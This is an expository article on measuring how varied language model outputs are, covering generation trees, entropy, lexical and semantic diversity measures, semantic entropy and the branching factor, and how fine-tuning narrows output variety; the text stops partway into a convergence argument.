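# Measuring the diversity of language model outputs with generation trees, and how fine-tuning changes it

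## How a language model's possible outputs form a tree

The output diversity of a large language model is how much its answers to one prompt differ from each other. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by drawing at random from probabilities they compute, so the same prompt often produces different texts. Models differ in how widely they spread their probability over possible texts. Researchers mainly measure this spread by calculating the uncertainty in the model's probabilities or by drawing many answers and comparing them. Much of the work concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Most measurements find that fine-tuning makes a model's answers more alike. Researchers agree less about how much of the variety disappears for good and how much moves to other places in the text.

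Variety is useful whenever someone uses a model more than once on the same problem. A programmer may request fifty attempts at a program and keep one that passes the tests, but fifty near-copies are little more useful than a single attempt. Similarly, a novelist who asks for ten openings to a story wants them to differ. On questions that divide people, such as politics or taste, a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer leaves out views that many people hold. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues more broadly in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that rare outputs matter because unusual knowledge contributes to innovation, rare events often determine whether a system is safe, and minority groups are already barely represented in the training text.

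More variety is not always better. A model that sometimes names Glasgow as the capital of Scotland gives more varied but worse answers than one that always names Edinburgh. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models*, link the same randomness to both useful diversity and hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact.

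### Tokens and sampling

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. For any text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The result is the next-token distribution. In the textbook's running example the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. (Real vocabularies have many thousands of entries. The example keeps four.)

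To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end-of-text token. This token is part of the vocabulary and has its own probability at every step, so both the length and the wording of an answer are random.

Whoever runs the model can reshape the distribution before each draw. The commonest control is temperature, written $\tau$, which divides every score $u_i$ before softmax:

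$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

In the January 2026 draft of the same book, Jurafsky and Martin work this out for the four tokens:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Temperature 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and near zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so produces the same text every time. Higher temperatures make the tokens closer to equally likely.

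The other two common controls remove the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. In the example, k = 2 leaves "all" at 0.57 and "the" at 0.43. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With p = 0.9, it keeps three tokens, since the first two total only 0.77 and the third brings the total to 0.92. The number of tokens top-p keeps changes from step to step. When one token has nearly all the probability, top-p keeps only that token, while top-k still keeps k − 1 improbable ones.

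Some sampling methods cut the tail because it contains so many very unlikely tokens. Together these tokens hold enough probability that unrestricted sampling occasionally picks one, and the sentence becomes incoherent. Slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture show the effect on the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France", unrestricted sampling with "accordion Tuesday gravel", and top-p at 0.9 with a remark about the city's architecture.

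These settings affect diversity measurements as well as output quality. Herbold and Lemmerich point out that choosing a temperature amounts to choosing a different language model, so a diversity figure means little without the settings used to produce it. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, for example, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) sample at temperature 1 with p = 0.9 and compute uncertainty from the distribution that remains after the cut. Users of closed models cannot always choose these settings. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores all three.

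### The generation tree

The possible outputs of a language model for a given prompt form a tree. The root is the prompt alone. Each node is a partial text, and each branch leaving it is a possible next token, labeled with that token's probability. A path ends with the end-of-text token, so the leaves are complete outputs. A rollout is a single sampled output, which corresponds to one path from the root to a leaf.

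The probability of an output $y_1, \dots, y_N$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities along its path:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_N \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In the textbook example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so a rollout begins "all the" about 34% of the time. Each token's probability depends on the whole text before it. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) stress in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that two paths ending in the same token can continue quite differently because their earlier tokens differ. For the same reason, branches never merge after they split.

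Any partial text therefore has its own subtree of possible continuations, and the variety within one subtree can differ greatly from the variety within a neighboring one. Rios-Sialer prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a love story about a nurse. Without further guidance, the stories defaulted to a female nurse in a heterosexual relationship. When the opening words made the nurse a man, same-sex couples became more frequent, although some continuations still changed the nurse to a woman. On this view, the familiar chat assistant is a set of paths through the tree, and refusals and gibberish are on other paths.

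Nobody can list the whole tree. Herbold and Lemmerich cite an OpenAI vocabulary of 199,997 tokens, which allows about $10^{53}$ sequences of ten tokens. Even top-k sampling with k = 2 leaves some $10^{30}$ paths of a hundred tokens. Measurements of real models rest on samples, and it helps to have one tree small enough to calculate in full:

```
prompt ─┬─ red (1/2) ─── end (1)
        └─ blue (1/2) ─┬─ sky (1/2) ─── end (1)
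                       └─ sea (1/2) ─── end (1)
```

Suppose a model's first token is "red" or "blue", each with probability 1/2. The text stops after "red", but "blue" is followed by "sky" or "sea", each with probability 1/2, before the text stops. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives "red" a probability of 1/2, and "blue sky" and "blue sea" 1/4 each. Although the three outputs are not equally likely, temperature has no effect on their probabilities, because it adjusts each token choice separately and every choice in this tree is either even or certain.

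### Entropy and the effective number of outputs

Entropy is the standard measure of how uncertain a random outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For a fixed number of options, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely. In the red/blue tree, −log₂ p is 1 bit for the output with probability 1/2 and 2 bits for each of the two outputs with probability 1/4. Weighting these values by their probabilities gives an entropy over complete outputs of ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits.

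The chain rule reaches the same number one token at a time. It states that the entropy of a sequence equals the entropy of its first token, plus the expected entropy of the second given the first, and so on:

$$H(Y_1, \dots, Y_N \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} H(Y_t \mid x, Y_1, \dots, Y_{t-1})$$

The first token of the small tree contributes 1 bit. The second contributes 1 bit if the first was "blue" and nothing if it was "red", so it contributes half a bit on average. Tokens that are certain, such as the end of the text after "sky", contribute nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore pad short outputs with end-of-text tokens of probability 1, so that all outputs can be treated as the same length.

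The chain rule is useful because it works on samples. The uncertainty of the next token at a node is that node's local entropy, and a program can add up the local entropies along a rollout. They sum to 1 bit along the "red" path and 2 bits along either "blue" path. Half of all rollouts are red and half are blue, so the average over many rollouts converges on the correct value of 1.5 bits, even though no single path gives it. Yang and colleagues show that, for any tree, the sum along a sampled path is an unbiased estimate of the entropy of the whole tree. A few dozen rollouts can therefore be enough to estimate the entropy of a tree that is far too large to write down. Herbold and Lemmerich warn against relying on a single rollout. If a model starts with "foo" 49% of the time and "bar" 49% of the time, a rollout that starts with "foo" gives no information about the uncertainty further down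 the "bar" side.

Bits are hard to picture, so papers often convert entropy into an effective number, which is the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. Yang and colleagues compare it to the number of faces on a fair die, and ecologists count species in the same way. The effective number equals the base of the logarithm raised to the power of the entropy. For the red/blue tree, it is $2^{1.5} \approx 2.83$ outputs, slightly under three because the three outputs are not equally likely. If one output had probability 0.98 and the other two had 0.01 each, it would be only 1.12. Papers in this field use natural logarithms, which give the red/blue tree an entropy of 1.04, but the effective number is still $e^{1.04} \approx 2.83$ because it doesn't depend on the base.

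The same conversion works for single tokens and complete texts. For the four possible next tokens after "So long and thanks for", the effective number of options is 3.4 at temperature 1, 2.5 at temperature 0.5 and 1.2 at temperature 0.1. For complete texts, Cheng and colleagues interpret the exponential of the total entropy as the effective number of plausible outputs.

This kind of entropy is computed over strings, regardless of their meaning, so "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" and "It is Edinburgh" count as two leaves even if the difference doesn't matter to the reader. One remedy is to group the leaves before computing the entropy. *Entropy-Tree* (2026) presents a way of generating text that splits at selected tokens and follows several of the most probable continuations from each. It then extracts the final answer from every leaf and computes the entropy over answers, as earlier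 methods did with repeated independent samples. If we group the small tree's three outputs by color, we get two answers, with an entropy of 1 bit and an effective number of 2.

### The stages of training

Training sets the probabilities on the branches, and developers do it in stages. The usual order is:

1. Pretraining maximizes the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token, across enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. The product is a base model.
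2. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or instruction tuning, maximizes the same kind of probability on example answers to instructions, counting only the tokens of the answer.
3. Preference tuning raises the probability of answers that people, or another AI model, judged better than an alternative.
4. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) maximizes the rate at which answers pass an automatic check, such as a known solution to a mathematics problem.

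Preference tuning comes in two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judgments, and then train the language model to score well with it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the objective as

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( \pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \right)$$

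Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, the model that tuning started from. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's distribution over answers moves away from the reference policy's, and the constant $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, again relative to the reference policy.

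The first two stages fit a model to a body of text, with whatever variety that text has. The last two maximize a score.

Released assistants have usually gone through several of these stages, often more than once. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the early template, used SFT followed by RLHF. Lambert describes later recipes that are longer. Tülu 3, which is fully open, used SFT on about a million examples, then about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1 was first trained on more than 100,000 worked samples of reasoning, then with large-scale RLVR. It then had another round of SFT on about 800,000 samples, and finally reinforcement learning on a mixture of verifiable and preference rewards. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and merging their skills into a final model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists.

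This history makes the field's most common experiment hard to interpret. The experiment compares a base model with the version its developer released under a name like "Instruct" or "Chat". Yang and colleagues, for example, class a model as aligned if it has had instruction tuning, RLHF or both, and their standard example compares Llama-2-13B with Llama-2-13B-Chat. If the chat version's outputs are less varied, the cause could be SFT, preference tuning or both. The prompts can also differ, since Yang and colleagues wrap those for aligned models in the developer's official chat template, and a different prompt is the root of a different tree. To isolate preference tuning, researchers need to compare copies of the model from just before and just after that stage, using the same prompts and sampling settings.

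## Measuring diversity by comparing sampled answers

A researcher can measure diversity by sending a model the same prompt ten or twenty times and calculating how much the answers differ. This requires only the text of the answers, so it works even when the company selling access to a closed model does not provide the next-token probabilities needed to add up local entropies along a rollout.

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Scotland?" ten times and words its answer differently each time:

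| Meaning | Answers |
|---|---|
| Edinburgh (7) | Edinburgh. / It's Edinburgh. / The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh. / Scotland's capital is Edinburgh. / Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland. / That would be Edinburgh. / The Scottish capital is Edinburgh. |
| Glasgow (3) | Glasgow. / It's Glasgow. / The capital of Scotland is Glasgow. |

A human reader counts two different answers here, one given seven times and the other three times. Automatic measures can approximate this count only if they distinguish differences in meaning from differences in wording.

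### Counting distinct words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The oldest measure, Distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams in all the answers, $N$, by the total number, $C$:

$$\text{Distinct-}n = \frac{N}{C}$$

The ten answers contain 37 words, 13 of them distinct, so Distinct-1 is 0.35. They contain 27 two-word sequences, 17 of them distinct, so Distinct-2 is 0.63. These scores take little compute and need no second model, but they depend only on wording. If every "Glasgow" were changed to "Edinburgh", the answers would all agree on the capital, but Distinct-1 would only fall to 0.32.

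Distinct-n also falls as texts get longer. Psychologists ran into this in the 1940s, when they used the ratio to study children's speech. Every extra word raises the total, but only a word that the child has not used before raises the number of different ones. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, drew texts of increasing length from one fixed distribution of words and found that the score dropped sharply. They proposed the expectation-adjusted version, EAD, which divides $N$ by the number of different tokens one would expect after $C$ draws from a vocabulary of $V$ equally likely tokens:

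$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a given token appears at least once. Liu and colleagues tested both scores on replies from ten dialogue systems. EAD agreed better with crowdworkers' ratings of diversity, with a rank correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.42 on one dataset and 0.65 compared with 0.62 on another.

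EAD's weakness is that it assumes all tokens are equally likely. Real text repeats common words much sooner than uniform draws would, and on Twitter data EAD still declined with length. The adjustment is also small for the few answers that most studies collect per prompt. For example, sixteen answers of 200 tokens each contain 3,200 tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,522, the size Liu and colleagues used, the expected number of different tokens is about 3,040, so EAD is only 5% higher than Distinct-1. For longer n-grams, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sets $V$ to the vocabulary size raised to the power n, which is so large that the adjustment practically disappears from n = 2 onwards. EAD values from papers that define $V$ differently are not comparable.

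### Embedding distances and the Vendi score

To compare meanings, researchers usually pass each answer through an embedding model, which converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The commonest measure of semantic diversity is the mean pairwise cosine distance between the embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$ of the answers:

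$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\right)$$

Papers apply this formula to different collections of text. Guo, Shang and Clavel, in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, take one output from each of many prompts, which measures variety across prompts. A model that gave the same reply to a prompt every time could still do well on that test, because the prompts differ. The variety discussed here is variety among answers to a single prompt. (Guo and colleagues also halve each distance, so that the result always lies between 0 and 1.)

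An ideal embedding model would map all the Edinburgh answers to one direction and all the Glasgow answers to another at right angles to it. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 would differ, so the mean distance would be 21/45, or about 0.47. One minus the mean distance estimates the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers are the same.

The mean distance becomes insensitive when there is a lot of variety. For a model that gives m unrelated answers equally often, it approaches 1 − 1/m. Going from two answers to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from 20 to 40 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.975. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, designed a measure that doubles in both cases. It starts from a matrix $K$ that holds the similarity of every pair of answers, with 1s on the diagonal. The Vendi score is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues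 $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

If every pair of answers is either identical (similarity 1) or unrelated (similarity 0), the nonzero eigenvalues are the fractions of answers in each group of identical answers. For the Scottish example they are 0.7 and 0.3, and the Vendi score is 1.84. Like the effective number of outputs of a tree, the score is an effective number. It ranges from 1, when all answers are the same, to n, when all are unrelated. Intermediate similarities give intermediate values. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score together with a measure of quality, because it doesn't compare answers with a reference text and a varied set of nonsensical answers would score well.

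Both formulas depend on how good the similarities are. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested an ordinary sentence encoder on 1,000 pairs, each made of a correct answer and a copy in which they had changed only the key fact. The contradictory answers had a mean cosine similarity of 0.91. If we put that value between the Edinburgh and Glasgow answers, and generously leave the paraphrases at 1, most of the disagreement vanishes:

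| Measure | Ideal similarities | Contradictions scored at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Vendi score | 1.84 | 1.17 |

General-purpose encoders mostly capture topic, so they can miss disagreement between answers to the same question. If a model is asked for the capital of Scotland ten times and names the wrong city three times, its answers would look nearly identical because they are all about the same topic. These encoders are better suited to comparing stories or essays, where different answers tend to be about different things.

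### From contradiction scores to semantic entropy

Natural language inference (NLI) classifiers offer another way to compare two texts. Such a classifier decides whether one text implies the other (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022) turns these labels into a diversity score:

$$s(y_i, y_j) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{contradiction} \\ 0 & \text{neutral} \\ -1 & \text{entailment} \end{cases}$$

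If the classifier labels every pair correctly, the ten answers produce 21 contradictions and 24 entailments, for an average score of −0.07. Two stories about unrelated people do not contradict each other, so the pair is neutral and scores 0, even though the stories are very different. One variant in the same paper therefore gives neutral pairs +1, and another multiplies each score by the classifier's confidence in the label.

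Semantic entropy uses the classifier to sort answers into groups instead. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it to predict when a model's answer is likely to be wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further to find confabulations, which are fluent false answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. The procedure has four steps:

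1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten at temperature 1, with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50.
2. Take the answers one by one and compare each with one member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the new answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts its own. The question goes in front of both answers, because the single word "Edinburgh" implies nothing without it.
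3. Add up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group and rescale the sums to total 1. If the probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the answers. This is the discrete version.
4. Calculate the entropy as usual, with the groups' probabilities in place of those of single texts.

If we count the ten answers about Scotland as ten different strings, their entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits and their effective number is 10. Grouping them gives shares of 0.7 and 0.3, an entropy of 0.88 bits and an effective number of 1.84. The Vendi score with ideal similarities was also 1.84, and Friedman and Dieng prove that it always equals the effective number when any two answers are either identical or unrelated.

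The last step is to average −log p over the groups, weighting each group by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires. Farquhar and colleagues do this, but *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) points out that the original estimator of Kuhn and colleagues gives every group equal weight. Equal weights would be right only if the groups themselves had been drawn at random according to their probabilities. For two groups with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, equal weighting gives 1.13 bits instead of 0.88.

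In tests covering 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy ranked a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one 79% of the time. Ordinary entropy, calculated without grouping answers by meaning, did so 69% of the time. This is good evidence that grouping removes irrelevant variation from factual answers, but it provides little evidence about how well the method measures variety in fiction.

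Classifier errors usually push semantic entropy up. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of their classifier's decisions by hand and found 93% to 96% of them correct. Hoche and colleagues gave such classifiers a harder test by pairing correct answers of very different lengths, like "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the capital, and the mean similarity was only 0.29. If a classifier put the two shortest Edinburgh answers in a group of their own, the entropy of the example would rise from 0.88 to 1.49 bits with no change in the answers themselves. Farquhar and colleagues report that in one case their method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

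Later work has mostly tried to improve how answers are compared. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that reads the question together with each answer, using a model's own correct and incorrect answers as training examples. When they replaced the usual comparison in existing methods with this encoder, error detection improved in 120 of 126 tests. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by the distances between their embeddings instead of using the classifier.

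Long answers are harder to compare because two paragraphs can agree on some points and differ on others. To apply the method to biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split them into 150 factual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy over new answers to those questions. Simply generating each sentence again would not have worked, because one attempt might describe the person's family and the next their profession. A short story can't be split into factual claims in this way. Almost every sampled story would form its own group, so the entropy would depend almost entirely on the number of samples.

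### Comparing a model with its training data

A model can answer the same prompt as many times as a researcher likes, but the human text it learned from usually contains only one continuation of any given opening. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, get around this with matrix-based conditional entropy. It needs only pairs of a prompt $x_i$ and one output $y_i$:

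$$H(Y \mid X) = H\left(\tfrac{1}{n} K_X \circ K_Y\right) - H\left(\tfrac{1}{n} K_X\right)$$

$K_X$ contains the similarities between prompts and $K_Y$ those between outputs. The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying the two matrices entry by entry, so two prompt-output pairs count as similar only if both their prompts and their outputs are similar. $H$ is the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues, as in the Vendi score. Subtracting the second term removes the variety that comes from the prompts.

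If all the prompts are identical, the second term is zero and the exponential of the result is the ordinary Vendi score of the outputs. If all the prompts are completely unrelated, both terms equal log n and the result is zero, however varied the outputs are. The method therefore relies on similar prompts, using their outputs, one per prompt, in place of repeated answers to a single prompt.

Wu and Farnia applied it to three model families with public training data: OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They took 20,000 openings of three to five tokens from each training corpus and compared the next two to four tokens in the corpus with the model's own continuation. The results, as effective numbers, were:

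| Model family | Training text | Unrestricted sampling | Top-p at 0.9 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 287 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 232 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 230 | 179 |

Even unrestricted sampling was 8% to 12% less diverse than the training text. The gap persisted in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in continuations of up to 64 tokens. It widened with longer continuations and narrowed with longer openings. These models were trained to predict text, so some diversity seems to be lost before any fine-tuning. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version cannot detect this earlier loss.

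The scores in the table reflect differences between continuations of similar openings, so they don't count the continuations a model might write after one particular opening. For example, OLMo scores 219 with greedy decoding, even though greedy decoding always produces the same continuation of a given opening. The scores also rise with the number of pairs, so only comparisons at equal sample size are meaningful.

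### How length distorts the measures

Fine-tuning tends to make answers longer, partly because human judges often prefer longer ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat length as a confounder that can by itself make answers seem less varied. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) argues that no conclusion about diversity is reliable unless it takes length into account.

With n-grams the cause is repetition, as in the children's speech, but embeddings have a different problem. An embedding model turns a text of any length into a vector of fixed size, often by averaging the vectors of all its tokens (mean pooling). Averages of many different things tend to resemble each other, so long texts end up close together. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) separates length from content by building longer texts by repeating the same content, joining neighboring sentences, or joining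 sentences picked at random. The embeddings crowded together more when the added sentences brought in new content, which suggests that length alone was not the main cause. A long story with varied content can therefore lose more of its distinctness than a repetitive one. The effect of length is also the subject of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026).

Both effects make a fine-tuned model look less varied than it is. The bias differs between measures, so adding a constant doesn't correct it. According to *Diverse, not Short* (2025), most diversity measures favor short texts, but one called DSI favors long ones. The paper corrects for this by ranking each text against others of the same length and reporting how many tenths of the ranking it moves up or down. Guo and colleagues instead calculate lexical diversity from a fixed random sample of 40,000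 n-grams per model. These corrections make long and short texts comparable, but they also discard length as a source of variety. Canopy entropy, explained in a later section, includes length.

### When wording and meaning disagree

Lexical and semantic measures can move in opposite directions. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) calculated EAD, embedding distance, an NLI score and the Vendi score on the same sets of 16 answers. They found that answers from fine-tuned versions of the open model Olmo 3 often varied more in wording but less in meaning than the base model's answers.

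Lexical and semantic measures can disagree because wording and meaning can vary separately. Sixteen stories can describe the same lonely lighthouse keeper in different words, while changing one word of "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" can make it a different answer. Distinct-n and EAD also combine repetition between answers with repetition inside them. A base model that gets stuck repeating a phrase would have a low lexical score even if its stories had nothing in common, and fine-tuning that stopped the repetition would raise the score without adding new ideas. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) also reports that semantic entropy correlates inconsistently with lexical measures, and argues that this is expected because they measure different things. Anyone claiming that a model has become less diverse therefore needs to specify which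 kind of diversity they mean.

### What small samples miss

Most of these studies use between ten and twenty answers per prompt, which is too few to find rare ones. An answer with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten attempts. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared discrete semantic entropy from small samples with an estimate from 100 answers and found the small-sample values too low on average. Their correction comes from ecologists, who use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many they have not seen at all. If $n$ answers fall into $k$ groups, of which $f_1$ contain a single answer, the estimated number of meanings is

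$$\hat{S} = \frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

For ten answers in five groups, three of which contain only one answer, the formula gives an estimate of about seven meanings. When every answer has a different meaning, the formula divides by zero, so McCabe and colleagues use an estimate based on pairwise similarities instead. Their corrected entropy had a smaller error than the usual version for all five models on all four datasets they tried.

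Sampling also works poorly when answers are very predictable. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) found that 30% to 50% of sampled short answers were exact duplicates, and that estimates from such samples varied a lot between runs. They replace random sampling with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step, and weight the answers by probability. This gives steadier estimates when a few answers have most of the probability. It would not suit stories, where the probability is spread over far more texts than a beam can hold.

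Small samples also understate the difference between a varied source and a concentrated one. *Growing a Tail* (Shur-Ofry, Horowitz-Amsalem et al., 2024) asked models from 2023 ten times each to name three influential people of the nineteenth century. At a temperature of 0.3, six of the models gave 30 names each, which included an average of 4.3 different people. Ten users of the social network X gave 28 names, which included 25 different people, and seven of the nine names in three further human replies were new. Ten replies may include nearly every name a model would give if it keeps returning to Darwin, Marx and Lincoln, but the ten human replies included only a small share of the names people would give. For the same reason, if a base model has many rare answers and its fine-tuned version has few, a sample of ten will tend to understate the gap between them.

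## The branching factor: how many next tokens are plausible

A model's next-token probabilities cover the tokens it could have drawn as well as the ones it did, so a measure based on them gets more information out of each sample than one based on the text alone. The branching factor (BF) turns these probabilities into a number of options per step. A BF of 1 means that every next token is certain, and a BF of 12 means that the choice of next token is, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

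The measure comes from Yang and Holtzman's *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon* (2025), which they later expanded with Li into *LLM Probability Concentration*, the version cited in earlier sections. They present BF as a way to interpret the entropy rate, the average uncertainty per generated token, and not as a new quantity. O'Connor (2013) had already described any exponentiated entropy as a branching factor in the blog post *Perplexity as branching factor; as Shannon diversity index*.

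### From the whole tree to one step

The exponential of a tree's total entropy is its effective number of outputs:

$$|\mathcal{T}| = \exp\left(H(Y_1, \dots, Y_N \mid x)\right)$$

Now picture a balanced tree in which every path is N tokens long and every node has B equally likely branches. It has $B^N$ leaves. If we require it to have as many leaves as the real tree has effective outputs, then $B^N = |\mathcal{T}|$, and taking the N-th root gives the branching factor:

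$$B = |\mathcal{T}|^{1/N} = \exp\left(\frac{H(Y_1, \dots, Y_N \mid x)}{N}\right)$$

A model with 1,024 effective outputs of ten tokens each has a BF of 2, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Its real tree may be far from balanced, with twenty plausible tokens at one node and only one at the next.

*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar name, "effective branching factor", for the exponential of the local entropy at a single node. This value is 3.4 after "So long and thanks for". The BF of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, averages over whole outputs.

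BF is also easy to confuse with perplexity, a standard score for language models that dates from speech recognition research in the 1970s. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the tokens of a text. Researchers usually compute it on text the model didn't write, and a low value means that the model predicts that text well. As Cheng and colleagues point out, BF involves no outside text. It describes how widely the model spreads its own outputs, so a model that is confidently wrong can have a low BF.

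### Estimating it from samples

Nobody can compute the total entropy of a real tree directly, but the chain rule makes it possible to estimate it from rollouts. For one prompt, the procedure is:

1. Sample M outputs. Yang and colleagues use 50.
2. Add up the local entropies along each output.
3. Divide each sum by the length of that output.
4. Average the M results and take the exponential.

As a formula, with $|y^{(i)}|$ for the length of the i-th output:

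$$B(x) \approx \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|y^{(i)}|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^{(i)}|} H\left(Y_t \mid x, y^{(i)}_1, \dots, y^{(i)}_{t-1}\right)\right)$$

The red/blue tree from the first section is small enough to work this out exactly. If we count the end-of-text token as a step, it has two kinds of path:

| Path | Share of rollouts | Steps | Sum of local entropies | Entropy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
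| red, end | 1/2 | 2 | 1 bit | 1/2 bit |
| blue, sky or sea, end | 1/2 | 3 | 2 bits | 2/3 bit |

The mean entropy per step is 0.583 bits, so the model effectively has $2^{0.583} \approx 1.50$ options at each step, although each node has either one or two.

The BF in this example depends on whether we count the final step, whose outcome is certain. If we left it out, both kinds of path would average exactly 1 bit per token and BF would be 2. In an output of 500 tokens, counting the final step would hardly matter.

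How to divide by length matters more. The derivation assumed a single length N for all outputs. We could meet that assumption by padding "red" with an extra end-of-text token, so that every path has three steps. The total of 1.5 bits would then give a BF of $2^{0.5} \approx 1.41$. The estimator instead divides each output by its own length, which gives 1.50. The two results agree when all outputs are equally long and differ more as lengths vary.

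A study also has to combine results across prompts. Yang and colleagues average the BFs of the individual prompts, while Cheng and colleagues average the entropy rates and then take the exponential. For two prompts with BFs of 2 and 8, the first method gives 5 and the second gives 4. The first method never gives a lower value than the second, so the two papers' values are not strictly comparable.

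### Long outputs and the convergence theorem

Computing the exact local entropy at each step requires the probability of every token that the sampling method could have chosen, but software for running models often returns only a few of these. *TreeAdv* (2026), which uses entropy to decide where to branch during reinforcement learning, works with the 20 most probable tokens because its software returns no more. The probability of the token that the model drew is much easier to get and store. For long outputs, Yang and colleagues therefore replace the sum of local entropies with the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of −log p over the drawn tokens. In effect, they compute the perplexity of the model's own samples.

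At any single step, −log₂ p of the drawn token is a poor substitute for the local entropy. After "So long and thanks for", the local entropy is 1.75 bits, but −log₂ p is 1.18 bits if the model draws "all" and 3.64 bits if it draws "that". The local entropy is the average of −log₂ p over all possible draws, so each draw gives a value above or below it, and these errors mostly cancel over a long output.

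Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, turned this into a theorem about language models, and Yang and colleagues give a simplified proof. Let $Z_t$ be the difference at step t between −log p of the drawn token and the local entropy. The argument runs as follows:

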